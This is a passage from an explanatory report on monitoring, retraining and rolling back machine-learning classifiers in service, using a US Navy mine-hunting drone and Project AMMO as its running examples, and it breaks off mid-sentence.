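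### Which clips to send

A sonar clip of 200 by 200 pixels takes about 40 kilobytes at one byte per pixel, so clips of all 2,000 contacts in a survey take about 80 megabytes. A full sonar recording of 50 gigabytes would take 46 days to send over a satellite link of 100 kilobits a second, so the crew have to recover the drone and download the recording by cable. During a ten-minute stop at the surface, the drone can send 7.5 megabytes over the same link, or about 180 clips with their records.

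It is better to reserve some of the 180 places for a random sample of contacts that raised no alarm. If every place went to a contact that raised one, engineers would learn a lot about the problem the monitor detected but nothing about the errors it missed.

Suppose 200 of the 2,000 contacts raised an alarm. The drone sends 100 of these, chosen at random, and 80 of the other 1,800. Analysts find that the classifier got 40 of the 100 wrong and 4 of the 80. Simply adding up the errors gives a rate of 44 in 180, or 24%, which is far too high because the drone favoured suspicious contacts. Each clip with an alarm stands for 2 contacts and each of the others stands for 22.5, so the corrected estimate is:

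(40 × 2 + 4 × 22.5) / 2,000 = 8.5%

This is why each clip has to be sent with its chance of selection. The estimate also suggests that slightly more than half of the errors, 90 out of 170, were among contacts that raised no alarm. Four errors are too few to confirm this, but they justify looking further when the full recording arrives.

The captain decides when to transmit, because a radio signal can reveal where the ship or drone is. Engineers can make the decision easier by separating the clips from their positions. A picture of a lump on the seabed is less sensitive than a map of a minefield, so more people may be allowed to label it, as long as a code links each clip to its full record. The ship should compare checksums, which are short numbers calculated from a file's contents, to confirm every file arrived intact. The drone should delete its own copy only after this check.

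### Finding the cause

The easiest check is a replay, in which engineers ashore run the same model version on the drone's raw data and compare the labels with those produced on the drone. If the labels differ, the fault lies in the drone's computer or in how engineers converted the model to run on it, and new training data won't fix the problem.

If the labels match, the next thing to check is the sensor. A second drone can survey the same strip, or the first can resurvey a strip it covered a month ago. If only one drone's images have become dimmer, its sonar probably needs repair. Retraining would then make matters worse, because the classifier would learn to recognise mines in dim images and the images would be too bright for it after the repair.

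After ruling out those faults, engineers look at the images. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, a vendor's account of work for a US Navy mine-clearance office, describes software that plots image embeddings on a two-dimensional map. Images with similar embeddings appear close together, so pictures of an unfamiliar seabed or object tend to form a separate clump. Engineers can open the clump to see what its images have in common. The software also highlights what influenced a wrong answer. The company's example is sonar images of planes that a model classified as ships.

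### Choosing a response

Retraining gets most of the attention, but it is slow and is only one of several options.

Changing a threshold takes minutes. When mines become rarer but look the same, engineers can correct the classifier's confidence with a formula:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a mine in the new channel / odds of a mine in the training data)

If 10% of training contacts were mines, the odds of a mine were 1 to 9. If 1% of contacts in the new channel are mines, the odds are 1 to 99, which is 11 times lower. For a contact that the classifier rated as 50% likely to be a mine, the odds therefore fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. This correction is right only if the original confidence was well calibrated and nothing else has changed.

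The navy may still be unable to use a higher threshold. Suppose it cuts the false-positive rate from 5% to 2% but also cuts the share of mines found from 90% to 85%. For every 10,000 contacts, of which 100 are mines, divers would check 198 false alarms instead of 495, but the classifier would miss 15 mines instead of 10. If the classifier is required to find at least 90% of mines, the higher threshold is not allowed, however many dives it saves.

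Narrowing the operating envelope, for instance by sending all contacts in weed to analysts, is also quick and is usually the right first step, even when retraining will follow. Replacing the model makes sense when another approved version already suits the new conditions, or when the current design cannot separate the classes no matter how much data it gets.

Leaving the model unchanged is a proper response to harmless drift. The engineers should still record their reasons, and they may need to reset the monitor so that the same smooth mud does not raise an alarm every day.

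The next table applies this to the drone.

| Evidence | Likely cause | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay ashore gives different labels | Faulty conversion or onboard computer | Return to the last working version and check the computer | Vehicle engineer |
| Images are dimmer on one drone only | Sonar fault | Repair the sonar and repeat the survey | Vehicle engineer |
| Mines and rocks look the same, but mines are rarer | Label shift | Change the threshold if the classifier still finds 90% of mines | Mission commander |
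| Errors cluster on weed, and few labelled images of weed exist | Input drift | Narrow the envelope and collect labels | Survey officer |
| Errors cluster on weed, and several hundred labelled images exist | Input drift | Retrain, and keep the envelope narrow until approval | Model developer, then approving official |
| Divers find mines in casings that look like boulders | Concept drift | Inspect "harmless" contacts, then add a camera or replace the model | Mine warfare commander |
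| Images look unfamiliar, but labels show that the classifier still finds 90% of mines | Harmless drift | Leave the model alone and reset the monitor | Head sonar analyst |

Several rows can apply at once. If a drone with a failing sonar is also over weed, the alarms will return after engineers fix the sonar. Engineers should therefore run the monitor again on the repaired drone before closing the case.

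### Labels, training and release

Analysts should label each clip without seeing the classifier's answer, since a confident "harmless" can sway them. When mines are rare, even a small error rate can fill the training set with false mines. Suppose analysts label 10,000 contacts, of which 100 are mines. They recognise every mine but also mistake 2% of the harmless objects for mines, which is 198 objects. About two-thirds of the "mines" in the new training set would then be rocks and scrap. If a second analyst checked every mine label and made independent mistakes at the same rate, only about four of the 198 would remain. In practice more would remain, because two analysts are likely to mistake the same objects for mines. Divers' findings should override both analysts' labels, so the record has to include the source of each label.

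Developers then train a new version on a mixture of old and new images, partly so that the classifier doesn't lose accuracy on sand as it learns from images of weed. They hold back some of the new images for testing, and should split the new images between the training and test sets by survey area. If they split them clip by clip, views of the same rock can end up in both sets, and the test score will be too high.

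The finished model has to fit on the drone. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI* describes software that shrinks models and compiles them for particular processors. One way to shrink a model is to store each parameter less precisely. A model with 100 million parameters takes 400 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter and 100 megabytes at 8 bits. Sending the smaller file over the satellite link from the earlier example would still take more than two hours, but sending it over a 10-megabit-per-second radio link to a nearby ship would take 80 seconds. The page describes the accuracy loss as "minimal" but gives no figure. Rounding the parameters can change the label a model assigns, so testers should base their approval on the compressed version.

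A release should contain both the new classifier and the monitor limits set for it. If a drone keeps the old limits, it will continue sending weedy contacts to analysts even though the new classifier can handle weed. If it gets the new limits but keeps the old classifier, it will accept labels that it shouldn't. Software should install both or neither, preferably on one drone before the other nine.

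The previous version should stay on board so that the crew can restore it without a connection. Rollback also restores the old weakness, so the fallback to analysts has to resume at the same time. The contacts that the withdrawn version labelled also need rechecking. If it marked 600 contacts as harmless before anyone noticed a problem, engineers can run the restored version on the saved clips and send an analyst every contact that the two versions label differently. The commander should be able to order a rollback without asking the developers, because waiting for an explanation leaves a suspect model in use.

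### How civilian teams handle alarms

Civilian teams often respond with far less diagnosis. Naveed, Grundy and their co-authors surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work on machine-learning systems, and 77% monitored their models in service. Of all respondents, 47% used automated monitoring, 19% checked by hand, 9% relied on user feedback and 2% combined these methods. When accuracy fell, they retrained the model, adjusted its training settings or rolled it back. Some had software that started retraining automatically when it detected drift. Automatic retraining may be reasonable for a shopping site with plentiful labels, but on the mine-hunting drone a sonar fault would lead to a badly trained classifier.

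Finding and fixing a problem took less than a day for 16% of participants, one or two days for 44%, and three days or more for 39%. These times are the participants' own estimates. They probably understate how long civilian retraining takes, because they also cover problems such as slow responses and overloaded servers, which engineers can often fix without changing the model.

Only about a third of the participants answered an open question about what made monitoring difficult. They most often mentioned extra work and cost, including false alarms that wore people down. Others reported trouble setting alarm levels and connecting monitoring tools to existing systems. Naveed and colleagues found that missing labels were not a major concern, which is nearly the opposite of the situation in mine hunting. Just 6% of the reported deployments were on devices such as phones, and the rest were mostly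 in data centres, where engineers can reach the model at any time.

When asked what they most wanted to monitor, one participant wrote in "model version and updates". Others may also have cared about this but not mentioned it because it was not among the options offered. A drone fleet must be able to match labels to versions to carry out most of the checks described above.

### Project AMMO

The US Navy's Project AMMO (usually expanded as Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) is the best-documented attempt to build such a pipeline for a military vehicle. The Navy already had recognition models on its underwater drones. According to Verdict (2024), it went to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) in 2022 because of concerns that the models were inaccurate and slow to adapt to enemy attacks or changing environments. *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with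 Domino*, a customer story by the project's main contractor, Domino Data Lab, adds that the Navy had no way to monitor and improve deployed models at scale.

DIU published its request on 31 May 2022, as Fiddler AI recounts. The Navy narrowed down 30 proposals with DIU's help, as Doug Beck, then DIU's director, said in March 2024. Five companies received agreements to build prototypes in autumn 2022:

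- Domino supplied the platform on which teams train models and which connects the other companies' tools.
- Arize AI supplied monitoring and, according to Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai*, software that groups similar data so that developers can spot new targets sooner.
- Fiddler AI supplied drift detection and the maps of image embeddings.
- Latent AI supplied compression and compilation for the drones' processors.
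- Weights & Biases also took part. It is best known for software that records training runs.

The recognition models came from outside the five. ExecutiveBiz, a trade publication that summarised DIU's June 2024 announcement, names Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as the developers. With commercial tools to handle deployment and tracking, the developers could concentrate on the models. The platform ran in a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for US government work. The team also separated software updates from hardware updates, so a new model no longer had to wait for work on the vehicle.

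The main public test was an Integrated Battle Problem, a Navy exercise, in autumn 2023. Cmdr. Eli Ford, a programme manager for underwater bomb disposal, said teams collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned the updated models to operators through the pipeline. The exercise therefore completed the slow loop. Ford did not say how many targets the models found before and after the update.

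The most widely repeated result is a 97% cut in the time needed to update the models. ExecutiveBiz attributes it to the exercise, and Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* describes it as a drop from six months to a few days. Maj. Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg in 2024 that deploying a model now took less than a week.

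The contractor's figures vary. In a press release of 17 June 2024, Domino Data Lab (2024) said deployment time had dropped from six months to two weeks and retraining time from 12 months to two weeks. Its customer story gives six days for each. A 97% cut from six months leaves about five and a half days, which fits the six-day figure, while two weeks would be a 92% cut. If deployment follows retraining, the total would be 12 days or four weeks. The two Domino pages also attribute the same remark, about updating drones with what they had just learned, to different people. The improvement is large on either set of figures, but mission planners would need to know which stages these times cover.

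All of these figures come from DIU or its contractors, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. They also leave out the time it takes to notice a problem, recover the data and get labels from divers. If those steps take 20 days, cutting the update from 182 days to six shortens the whole process from 202 days to 26, or by 87%. After that, a faster pipeline can save at most six more days, and the navy would gain more from sending divers sooner.

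A model updated in six days can still be poor at detecting mines. Alex Campbell of DIU told Bloomberg that the effort had halved the time needed to search the seabed for mines, and that missions used ten fewer sailors and were two days shorter. Those are real savings if the drones miss no more mines than before, but none of the published accounts gives the share of mines found or the number of false alarms. Commodore Shaun Lieb, whose task force used the system, said that his team had updated models quickly while "remaining confident in their performance". He is better placed to judge than a vendor, but he did not publish a measurement.

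Funding has grown quickly. Bloomberg reported a ceiling of $7.5 million for DIU's contracts with the five companies. In April 2025 Domino won another $16.5 million, and Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* reported that the work was expanding beyond mines. In late April 2026, during the effort to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million, according to *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026). The software combines data from side-scan sonar and cameras, tracks models' performance in the field and sends out corrections. The company repeated its claim that updates take days, and a Navy spokesman had no immediate comment.

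Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Stone that if drones had been trained on Russian mines in the Baltic, preparing them for Iranian mines in the strait would take a week instead of a year. This was an illustration, not a report of something the Navy had done. It also assumes that the Navy has labelled sonar images of Iranian mines or can make realistic ones. If the Navy has to find and identify the mines first, that time is added to the week.

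### Cameras on five destroyers

A newer contract applies a similar loop to ships with more power, more computing and a satellite link. On 22 October 2026 the company Applied Intuition announced that it would install a perception system on five of the US Navy's Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) reports that the system uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify other vessels, and warns the bridge crew about any on a dangerous course. It also produces digital records of each contact, reducing the need to copy from paper logs. Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026), a blog post, puts the contract's value at $25 million, a figure it credits to Breaking Defense.

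The contract grew out of a prototype, the Data Edge Collection Kit, which collected thousands of hours of sensor data for training. The company delivered the first kit in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026) quoted John Phelan, then Navy Secretary, as saying that the kit turned ships into "learning systems, not static platforms". The company kept the prototype separate from the ship's other systems so that it could move quickly. The new version shows its results to the crew, so its mistakes can now affect how they steer.

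According to Nexithon Technologies, software on the ship picks out useful clips and sends them ashore when bandwidth and security allow. Engineers on land retrain the models and send new versions back. No engineer is on board to supervise the selection, so the rule for choosing clips matters as much as it does on the drone. For example, if the software keeps only clips in which it detected a vessel, engineers will never see the fishing boats it missed.

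Labels should be easier to get than in mine hunting, because the crew can look at a ship through binoculars and most large merchant ships broadcast their identity by radio. Small wooden boats and hostile vessels often don't broadcast theirs, so labels will be scarcest for some of the contacts that matter most.

Naval Today reports that new versions can reach a destroyer without a visit to port. This removes a long wait, but port visits also gave engineers time to inspect the cameras and talk to the crew. A program that updates ships at sea has to schedule those checks separately, or engineers may mistake salt on a lens for drift for months. No public figures yet show how accurate the system is or how long an update takes.

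When Maven's algorithms failed in snow in Ukraine, the US military had to gather new satellite images. A destroyer that records continuously throughout the year has an advantage, because it may already have images of fog or ice when its model starts to perform poorly. Somebody still has to label them, and watching 2,000 hours of video once, at normal speed, would take one analyst about a working year.

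## When retraining comes too late or makes a model worse

A retrained model can arrive after the old one has dropped below the required performance, or it can perform worse than the old one.

### An eleven-day delay

Loop delay is the time from the start of drift to the arrival of a corrected model in the field. Suppose weed starts to spread across a channel. The mine classifier's accuracy begins at 92% and falls by one percentage point a day, and the mission requires it to stay above 85%. It reaches that limit after:

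(92 − 85) / 1 = 7 days

| Step | Days | Finished on day | Old model's accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| Transfer | 1 | 3 | 89% |
| Labelling | 3 | 6 | 86% |
| Training | 1 | 7 | 85% |
| Testing | 3 | 10 | 82% |
| Release | 1 | 11 | 81% |

The new model arrives on day 11, four days after the old one reached the limit. Training takes only one day, so faster computers would save little. No step takes as long as four days, so the navy has to shorten at least two. Cutting labelling and testing from three days each to one would bring the new model in on day 7, with no margin. Labelling is safer to cut first, because extra analysts can label the same clips sooner, while a shorter test may provide less evidence that the model works. The few days reported for a Project AMMO update cover only part of this delay.

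Faster detection also means the new model arrives sooner, but its training data is no fresher when it does. The engineers train on images that the drone recorded up to day 2, which are nine days old by day 11. This may not matter if accuracy is falling because a growing share of contacts lies in weed, since the images from day 2 already show weed. But if the weed keeps changing and the new model also loses a point a day, its accuracy on arrival is 92 − 9 = 83%, already below the limit. It would arrive above 85% only if all the steps after detection together took less than seven days.

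Until then, the fallback to human analysts has to make up the difference. Say that analysts label 95% of contacts correctly and take a random share *s* of them. On day 11, when the classifier is 81% accurate, they need:

0.81 × (1 − *s*) + 0.95 × *s* ≥ 0.85, so *s* ≥ 29%

With 500 contacts a day at five minutes each, that is about 12 hours of work on day 11 alone. They could take fewer if the monitor picks out the contacts most likely to be wrong.

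The navy can't wait until measured accuracy falls to 85% to start the fallback. Analysts finish labelling on day 6, but their labels describe images from day 2, when the classifier was 90% accurate. An engineer who takes 90% as the current figure will think five days remain when only one does. The fallback should therefore start on a projected date, or as soon as the monitor raises its alarm.

Accuracy rarely falls in proportion to how late the labels arrive. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on four streams of images with labels that arrived 10, 50 or 100 batches late. On a stream of 39 million photographs, accuracy was 20.2% with no delay and 11.7% with a delay of 100 batches. The first ten batches of delay caused about half of that loss, so a navy that shortens a very long delay may gain little until the delay becomes quite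 short. On satellite images, the loss built up more evenly. Extra computing power recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Reusing old labels worked better. Csaba and colleagues trained on stored, labelled images that resembled the newest unlabelled ones. This recovered at least 87% of the loss on pictures of landmarks, 16% to 33% on the large stream and almost nothing on school portraits. A navy with labelled images of weed from an earlier survey could train a stopgap model this way, without waiting three days for new labels.

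Delay also limits how often a team can retrain. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) simulated a pipeline that could handle only one new model at a time. When each model took 520 time steps to train and deploy but the schedule called for one every 500, the pipeline skipped every other scheduled retrain and completed about ten of the 20 budgeted. In the mine-hunting example, the steps after detection take nine days, so a team that planned to retrain weekly would end up retraining every two weeks.

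### Tracking aircraft on a carrier deck

One way to avoid most of these steps is to let the model learn while in service. The US Navy has studied this for aircraft carriers, where sailors identify the aircraft on deck by eye and update a digital display called the Ouija Board. *Computer Vision for Carriers* (Goodman, Hing and colleagues, 2023) describes PATRIOT, a prototype that would track the aircraft with the ship's existing cameras. Light and weather on deck vary a lot, so the same laboratory also designed a system that adapts to them. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of that system in simulation.

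The system contains several small neural networks, called experts, each trained on a different range of conditions. For every image, each expert returns an answer and a set of trust scores, such as its confidence and how closely the image resembles its training data. Another network, the manager, uses the scores to decide the final answer. If no expert scores well enough, the system stores the image, and a component called the retrainer later uses such images to train an expert. A second component, the replacer, swaps some of the old training images for new ones that the system has labelled with confidence.

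Each expert has one set of parameters in reserve and another that keeps learning. The learning set replaces the reserve only if it meets the performance standards and the reserve either fails them or does worse. A human must also approve the replacement, although users can turn this requirement off. A runtime monitor checks the trust scores and tests the experts for forgetting. It can warn the users, start retraining or shut the system down.

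Goodman and colleagues ran their tests on small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, not pictures of aircraft, and rotated them to represent changing conditions. Rotation makes the amount of drift easy to control, but naming a digit is much simpler than working out the position and heading of an aircraft in the rain. Rotation can also change the correct label for a digit, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, but it doesn't change which aircraft is in a picture.

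One expert learned from 80 images of digits rotated by 0 to 10 degrees. It labelled all 1,000 test images correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees, where guessing would score about 10%. The perfect score after so few training images suggests the task was very easy near the original conditions.

The researchers then started with experts trained on digits rotated by 0 to 20 degrees and increased the rotation at each step. In the trials labelled quickly changing, the rotation increased by 10 degrees a step, and neither retraining nor replacing data helped significantly. In those labelled slowly changing, it increased by 5 to 20 degrees a step, and retraining with a fast replacer kept the system useful well beyond its original range. With a slow replacer, or with no retraining, confidence fell so low that the monitor raised an alarm.

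These trials don't show that such a system can keep up only with slow change, though that is plausible. The "fast" rate of 10 degrees lies inside the "slow" range, whose midpoint is 12.5. The difference in results could come from how the team sampled the images or from chance, since each result is an average of only three runs and the paper reports no significance test. The trials show that retraining sometimes helps on an easy task, but not how fast a carrier deck can change before the system fails.

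### Learning from its own wrong labels

The replacer is the riskiest part of the design because nobody checks the labels it uses. O'Shea (2022), in *A Framework for Certification of Continuous Learning Systems*, explains that the replacer lets the training data change over time while keeping some of the original images. If the system confidently mistakes a tilted 7 for a 1, that image can enter the training set as a 1, and the next version is more likely to repeat the mistake.

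Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, show that a model that keeps adapting can become far less accurate than one that never adapts. They tested models that adjust themselves after each batch of photographs without correct labels, while software distorts the photographs in gradually changing ways. On the hardest stream, a model that never adapted was right 14.8% of the time, while a self-adapting method called CMF was right only 1.8% of the time. On the easiest stream, CMF was right 61.5% of the time and the fixed model 54.9%, so a trial in easy conditions would have made CMF look like an improvement.

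Models that fail in this way end up assigning almost every image to a few classes. A mine classifier might eventually label every contact as harmless, and if 1% of contacts were mines, it would still be 99% accurate.

The simplest safeguard is to restore the original parameters at regular intervals. *RDumb* (2023), which proposed this, found that every self-adapting method it tested eventually did worse than a fixed model in some conditions. In tests by Lim and colleagues, regular resets raised one method's accuracy from 1.2% to 23.3% on the hardest stream. Resetting only the layers nearest the output, and only when predictions became concentrated in a few classes, raised it to 24.5%. The best combination reached only 28.1%, so a reset can stop a collapse and still leave the model too inaccurate to use.

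Waiting for real labels is safer and often no less accurate. Csaba and colleagues gave 12 methods of learning from unlabelled images the same computing budget as a model that simply waited for its late labels. None did better overall, although there were gains of up to 2.3 percentage points on the school portraits. For the mine hunter, the rule could be that only a diver, a camera image or an analyst can supply a training label. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) describes a general vision model whose developers follow a similar rule. When the model disagrees with a label, people investigate, and they change the label only after a review. The developers also keep a fixed set of images out of all training and check each new version against it.

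### Forgetting old conditions

Retraining a model only on data from new conditions can make it worse in the old ones, even if the labels are correct. Training on images of weed changes the same parameters that the classifier uses on sand, and nothing in the new data penalises it for misclassifying sand. Engineers call the result catastrophic forgetting. In a test reported in *Teach YOLO to Remember* (2025), an object detector retrained on new classes alone scored 72.8 out of 100 on those classes and 0.0 on the old ones.

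In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026) measured catastrophic forgetting on radar signals, with funding from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They trained a network on 54 types of signal, split into ten groups and taught one group at a time, then tested it on all 54. The table shows average F1 scores for the easier version of the task, in which the network is told which group each signal belongs to.

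| Training method | One pass over the data | Five passes |
|---|---|---|
| New signals only | 21% | 25% |
| New signals, with a penalty for changing important parameters | 51% | 59% |
| New signals mixed with a small store of old ones (replay) | 59% | 67% |
| All signals so far | 68% | 73% |

The replay store held 5,120 samples, about 1% of the training data, yet plain replay closed 77% to 88% of the gap between the worst and best methods. In the harder version, where the network had to choose among all 54 types, it closed only 46% to 55%. Neither version quite matches mine hunting, where the classes stay the same and the seabed changes, so these percentages may not apply there.

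The penalty method in the table is called elastic weight consolidation. Barari and Barari (2025), in *Continual Learning Models in Aviation Systems*, explain it with a fault detector that has learned about one type of aircraft engine and now has to learn about another. Training minimises:

error on new data + sum over all parameters of (*λ*/2) × *F* × (*θ* − *θ*old)²

Here *θ* is the current value of a parameter, *θ*old is its value after training on the first engine, and *F* measures how much that parameter matters for the first engine. A larger *λ* better protects old knowledge but makes new knowledge harder to learn. The paper gives no measurements, and the method did worse than replay in the radar tests. It could still be useful where secrecy rules prevent a team from keeping the old data.

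Generated data are a poor substitute for stored data. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) tested replay with computer-generated street scenes labelled by an earlier model. The new model forgot more than one trained on bad-weather images alone, because errors in the generated scenes and their labels carried over. Using a separate model for each kind of weather prevented all forgetting, because the software that chose between them never picked the wrong one. That software only had to tell clear conditions from bad ones, and telling thin weed from thick may be harder.

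Forgetting is mainly a danger for models that learn on board or in a hurry, because engineers ashore can usually train on all the old and new images together.

### Collecting only what the old model noticed

Even a complete archive of correctly labelled images can mislead if the old model determined what went into it. Suppose a channel contains 80 ordinary mines and 20 disguised ones. The classifier finds 76 of the ordinary mines but only two of the disguised ones, and divers check only the contacts it calls mines. The archive gains 78 confirmed mines, of which fewer than 3% are disguised, compared with 20% in the channel. A model retrained on this archive will have few disguised mines to learn from, and its detections will determine what divers check next.

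*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a model retrained only on the cases it accepted can end up arbitrarily far from the right solution, even if the model has no effect on what it predicts. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining on data shaped by a model's earlier outputs can make the model more useful while amplifying its biases, so higher overall accuracy doesn't rule out harm from retraining.

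Using a drift detector to choose the images avoids some of this bias but introduces another. In *Anomaly-ranked confirmation slows new-class learning*, Sasli and Coughlin (2026) trained classifiers on known types of interference in gravitational-wave detectors, leaving out one type at a time. They then added labelled examples of the missing type and retrained. The classifier recognised 66% of that type when given the 20 examples that a detector had ranked as most unusual, compared with 82% when given 20 random ones. It took about 18 of the detector's choices to match the benefit of ten random examples. The classifier learned the most unusual examples most easily, so labelling more of them taught it little about the rest.

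In practice, nobody can draw a random sample of a new kind of mine before knowing which contacts belong to it, so Sasli and Coughlin also tested a mixed stream, in which some labels went to other types. With 20 labels, the detector's top choices included an average of 15.6 examples of the new type, against 12.9 for random picks from its alarms. But recognition was lower with the top choices, at 57% against 66%.

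They also tried a compromise in the simpler test, labelling the detector's top two choices, retraining the classifier, and then picking further examples at random from those the new classifier flagged. With ten labels, this recovered 63% of the loss on the interference data and 72% on photographs, but it didn't help on heart recordings. A navy could start the same way after finding the first disguised mines. It would still need random checks of "harmless" contacts, because this method cannot select a mine that both the detector and the new classifier miss.

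### Retraining in response to noise

Sometimes a model's measured accuracy falls by chance, even though nothing has changed. Suppose a classifier is steadily 90% accurate, and analysts label 100 random contacts each week. If the navy retrains whenever measured accuracy is below 88%, chance alone will trigger retraining in about 20% of weeks, or about ten times a year.

Dasari found a similar problem in simulations where drift began halfway through the data. A rule that retrained when recent errors passed a threshold used 66% to 77% of its retrains before the drift began. With the fastest pipeline, it averaged 11.7 retrains before the drift and none after. A slower pipeline raised the model's accuracy after sudden drift from 49% to 72%, because the wait between retrains left some of the retraining budget for later. On card-fraud data, a statistical detector used up its budget on false alarms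 in 51 of 54 trial set-ups.

Retraining on a fixed schedule is one safeguard. After sudden drift in these simulations, it gave an average accuracy of 70%, compared with 62% for retraining triggered by an error threshold. However, the models were simple and received correct labels immediately. Either approach would be harder for a navy whose labels arrive late or rarely.

Needless retraining mostly wastes effort, but it can also damage a model. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) reports that one oversensitive drift detector used more energy than scheduled retraining and caused a 1% drop in a standard measure of how well the model separates classes. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) recommends weighing the resources retraining uses against the harm from the mistakes it would prevent, and derives an upper limit on how many retrains are worthwhile. For a navy, those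 resources include analysts' time and tests at sea as well as computing.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with more checks. It retrains only after a drift alarm, and only if it has enough labels and has measured a fall in accuracy. Otherwise it alerts a person and keeps the current model. A new model first handles part of the incoming data, and the system restores the old one if the new one does worse. In tests with known drift dates, the system retrained before the drift one-eighth to one-third as often as one that retrained at every alarm. But its overall score, which counted both mistakes and the cost of retraining, was lower on most of those tests. It scored higher only on some data streams, and only when retraining was fairly expensive.

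### Corrupted training data

Drift alarms can also come from bad data. Retraining on data that an opponent has corrupted does the same kind of damage as retraining on images from a faulty sonar. An opponent who knows that the navy retrains on its survey data has a reason to corrupt that data. The effect may last longer than that of a disguised mine, because it can spread to every drone that receives the new model.

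The navy can keep new data separate until someone has checked its source, require independent evidence for labels that would change the classifier's behaviour, and limit how much of the training set comes from any one place. It should also keep an older model and a test set that new data cannot affect.

Software can help find wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested a method that flags suspicious training examples, removes them and retrains the model. Accuracy rose in all 22 settings with wrong labels, by 11.5 percentage points on average. Removing the same number of random examples raised or lowered accuracy by less than two points. When the labels were clean, the method removed at most 1.2% of the examples and accuracy barely changed.

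This result is encouraging for ordinary labelling errors, but the test did not include an opponent trying to make false examples look normal. Automatic removal could also do harm in mine hunting. If 1% of 10,000 training images show mines, removing 1.2% of the set could delete all 100 of them. Analysts should review flagged images before anyone deletes them.

Evidence for rollback is weaker. Sadeghian and colleagues simulated a period of corrupted inputs. Their system restored the older model but still scored lower than systems that only retrained. The fault was temporary, so those systems could probably recover by retraining on clean data once it ended. If an opponent were corrupting the inputs, the navy might not get clean data to retrain on.

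Testing new models on part of the data first also had a drawback. When one retrain counted as much as one wrong prediction, removing this step, and rollback with it, improved the score on 11 of 13 streams. The consequences are very different for a navy, since a bad update could make every drone in the fleet miss mines, but it still has to account for the time each check takes. Holding new data for two days would increase the loop delay in the example from 11 days to 13, and human analysts would have to cover the extra two days.

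## Predictive mitigation compared with reactive patching

In the example of the eleven-day delay, engineers started work only after the monitor had detected weed in the channel. This was reactive patching, which means changing a model after someone has observed drift or failure in service. If weed grows there every summer, the engineers could have trained and tested a model for it in the spring. That would have been predictive mitigation, in which engineers act on a forecast before performance falls below the required level.

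### What triggers the action

| Trigger | Example | Type of action |
|---|---|---|
| Observed failure | A diver finds a mine that the classifier called a rock | Reactive |
| Observed drift | The monitor raises an alarm over images of weed | Reactive |
| Forecast of drift | Survey records suggest that weed will cover the channel by August | Predictive |
| Planned change of theatre | The ship sails for a rocky coast in six weeks | Predictive |

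A planned move is the easiest change to anticipate because the navy sets the date and only has to forecast the conditions at the destination. Weed growth is harder to anticipate because it may come early or late, and in some years there may be hardly any.

Retraining on an early alarm is harder to classify. For example, weed might now appear in 15% of images, up from 5%, while the classifier still finds 91% of mines. Engineers who retrain because of the alarm are patching reactively, even if they finish before the detection rate drops below 90%. If they plot the spread of the weed, conclude that it will reach 40% of images in three weeks and retrain for that level, they are acting on a forecast. Both decisions rely on the alarm being right, but the second also relies on the weed continuing to spread.

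Retraining early may bring little benefit. *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (2025) describes software that delayed retraining during small shifts without a significant loss of accuracy. For a navy, an early alarm is usually a better reason to start collecting labels than to release a new model, because labels take days to obtain and will be useful whether or not the weed spreads.

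Calendar retraining is partly predictive and partly reactive. The interval is based on a guess about how fast conditions will change, but the training data come from past conditions. A model retrained on 1 July with images from April to June has learned little about the weed in August. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared monthly retraining with retraining after a drift alarm, using models that forecast how much processor time and memory computers will need. Drift-triggered retraining gave more accurate forecasts for half of the data series. For one machine, monthly retraining was usually much better.

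*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) compared three ways to decide when to update a model that predicts which flights will arrive late: a fixed schedule, a drift threshold, and a policy that learns from past results when an update is worthwhile. The learned policy made about nine updates and achieved an F1 score of 0.21, while the fixed schedule made nearly 60 and scored 0.17. The drift threshold scored 0.15. But about 17.5% of flights in the data were late, so a program that called every flight late would have scored 0.30. Since all three methods scored lower than that, the experiment is poor evidence for choosing between them.

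### Forecasting the next data

*DDG-DA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for handling drift that follows a pattern. The method forecasts what the next batch of data will look like and retrains the model on old examples chosen to match that forecast.

In the electricity test, the method was trained on many past weeks. For each week, it took the preceding year of data and weighted every example based on how similar that part of the year was to more recent periods. A simple model trained on the weighted examples then predicted demand for the week, and the method adjusted how it assigned weights to reduce the error. Once trained, the method could weight the latest year's data for an upcoming week, and the full model was trained on that weighted data.

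A navy could apply the same idea to its archive. If 8,000 of its labelled contacts lie on sand and 2,000 in weed, and it expects an even split in August, the weights are:

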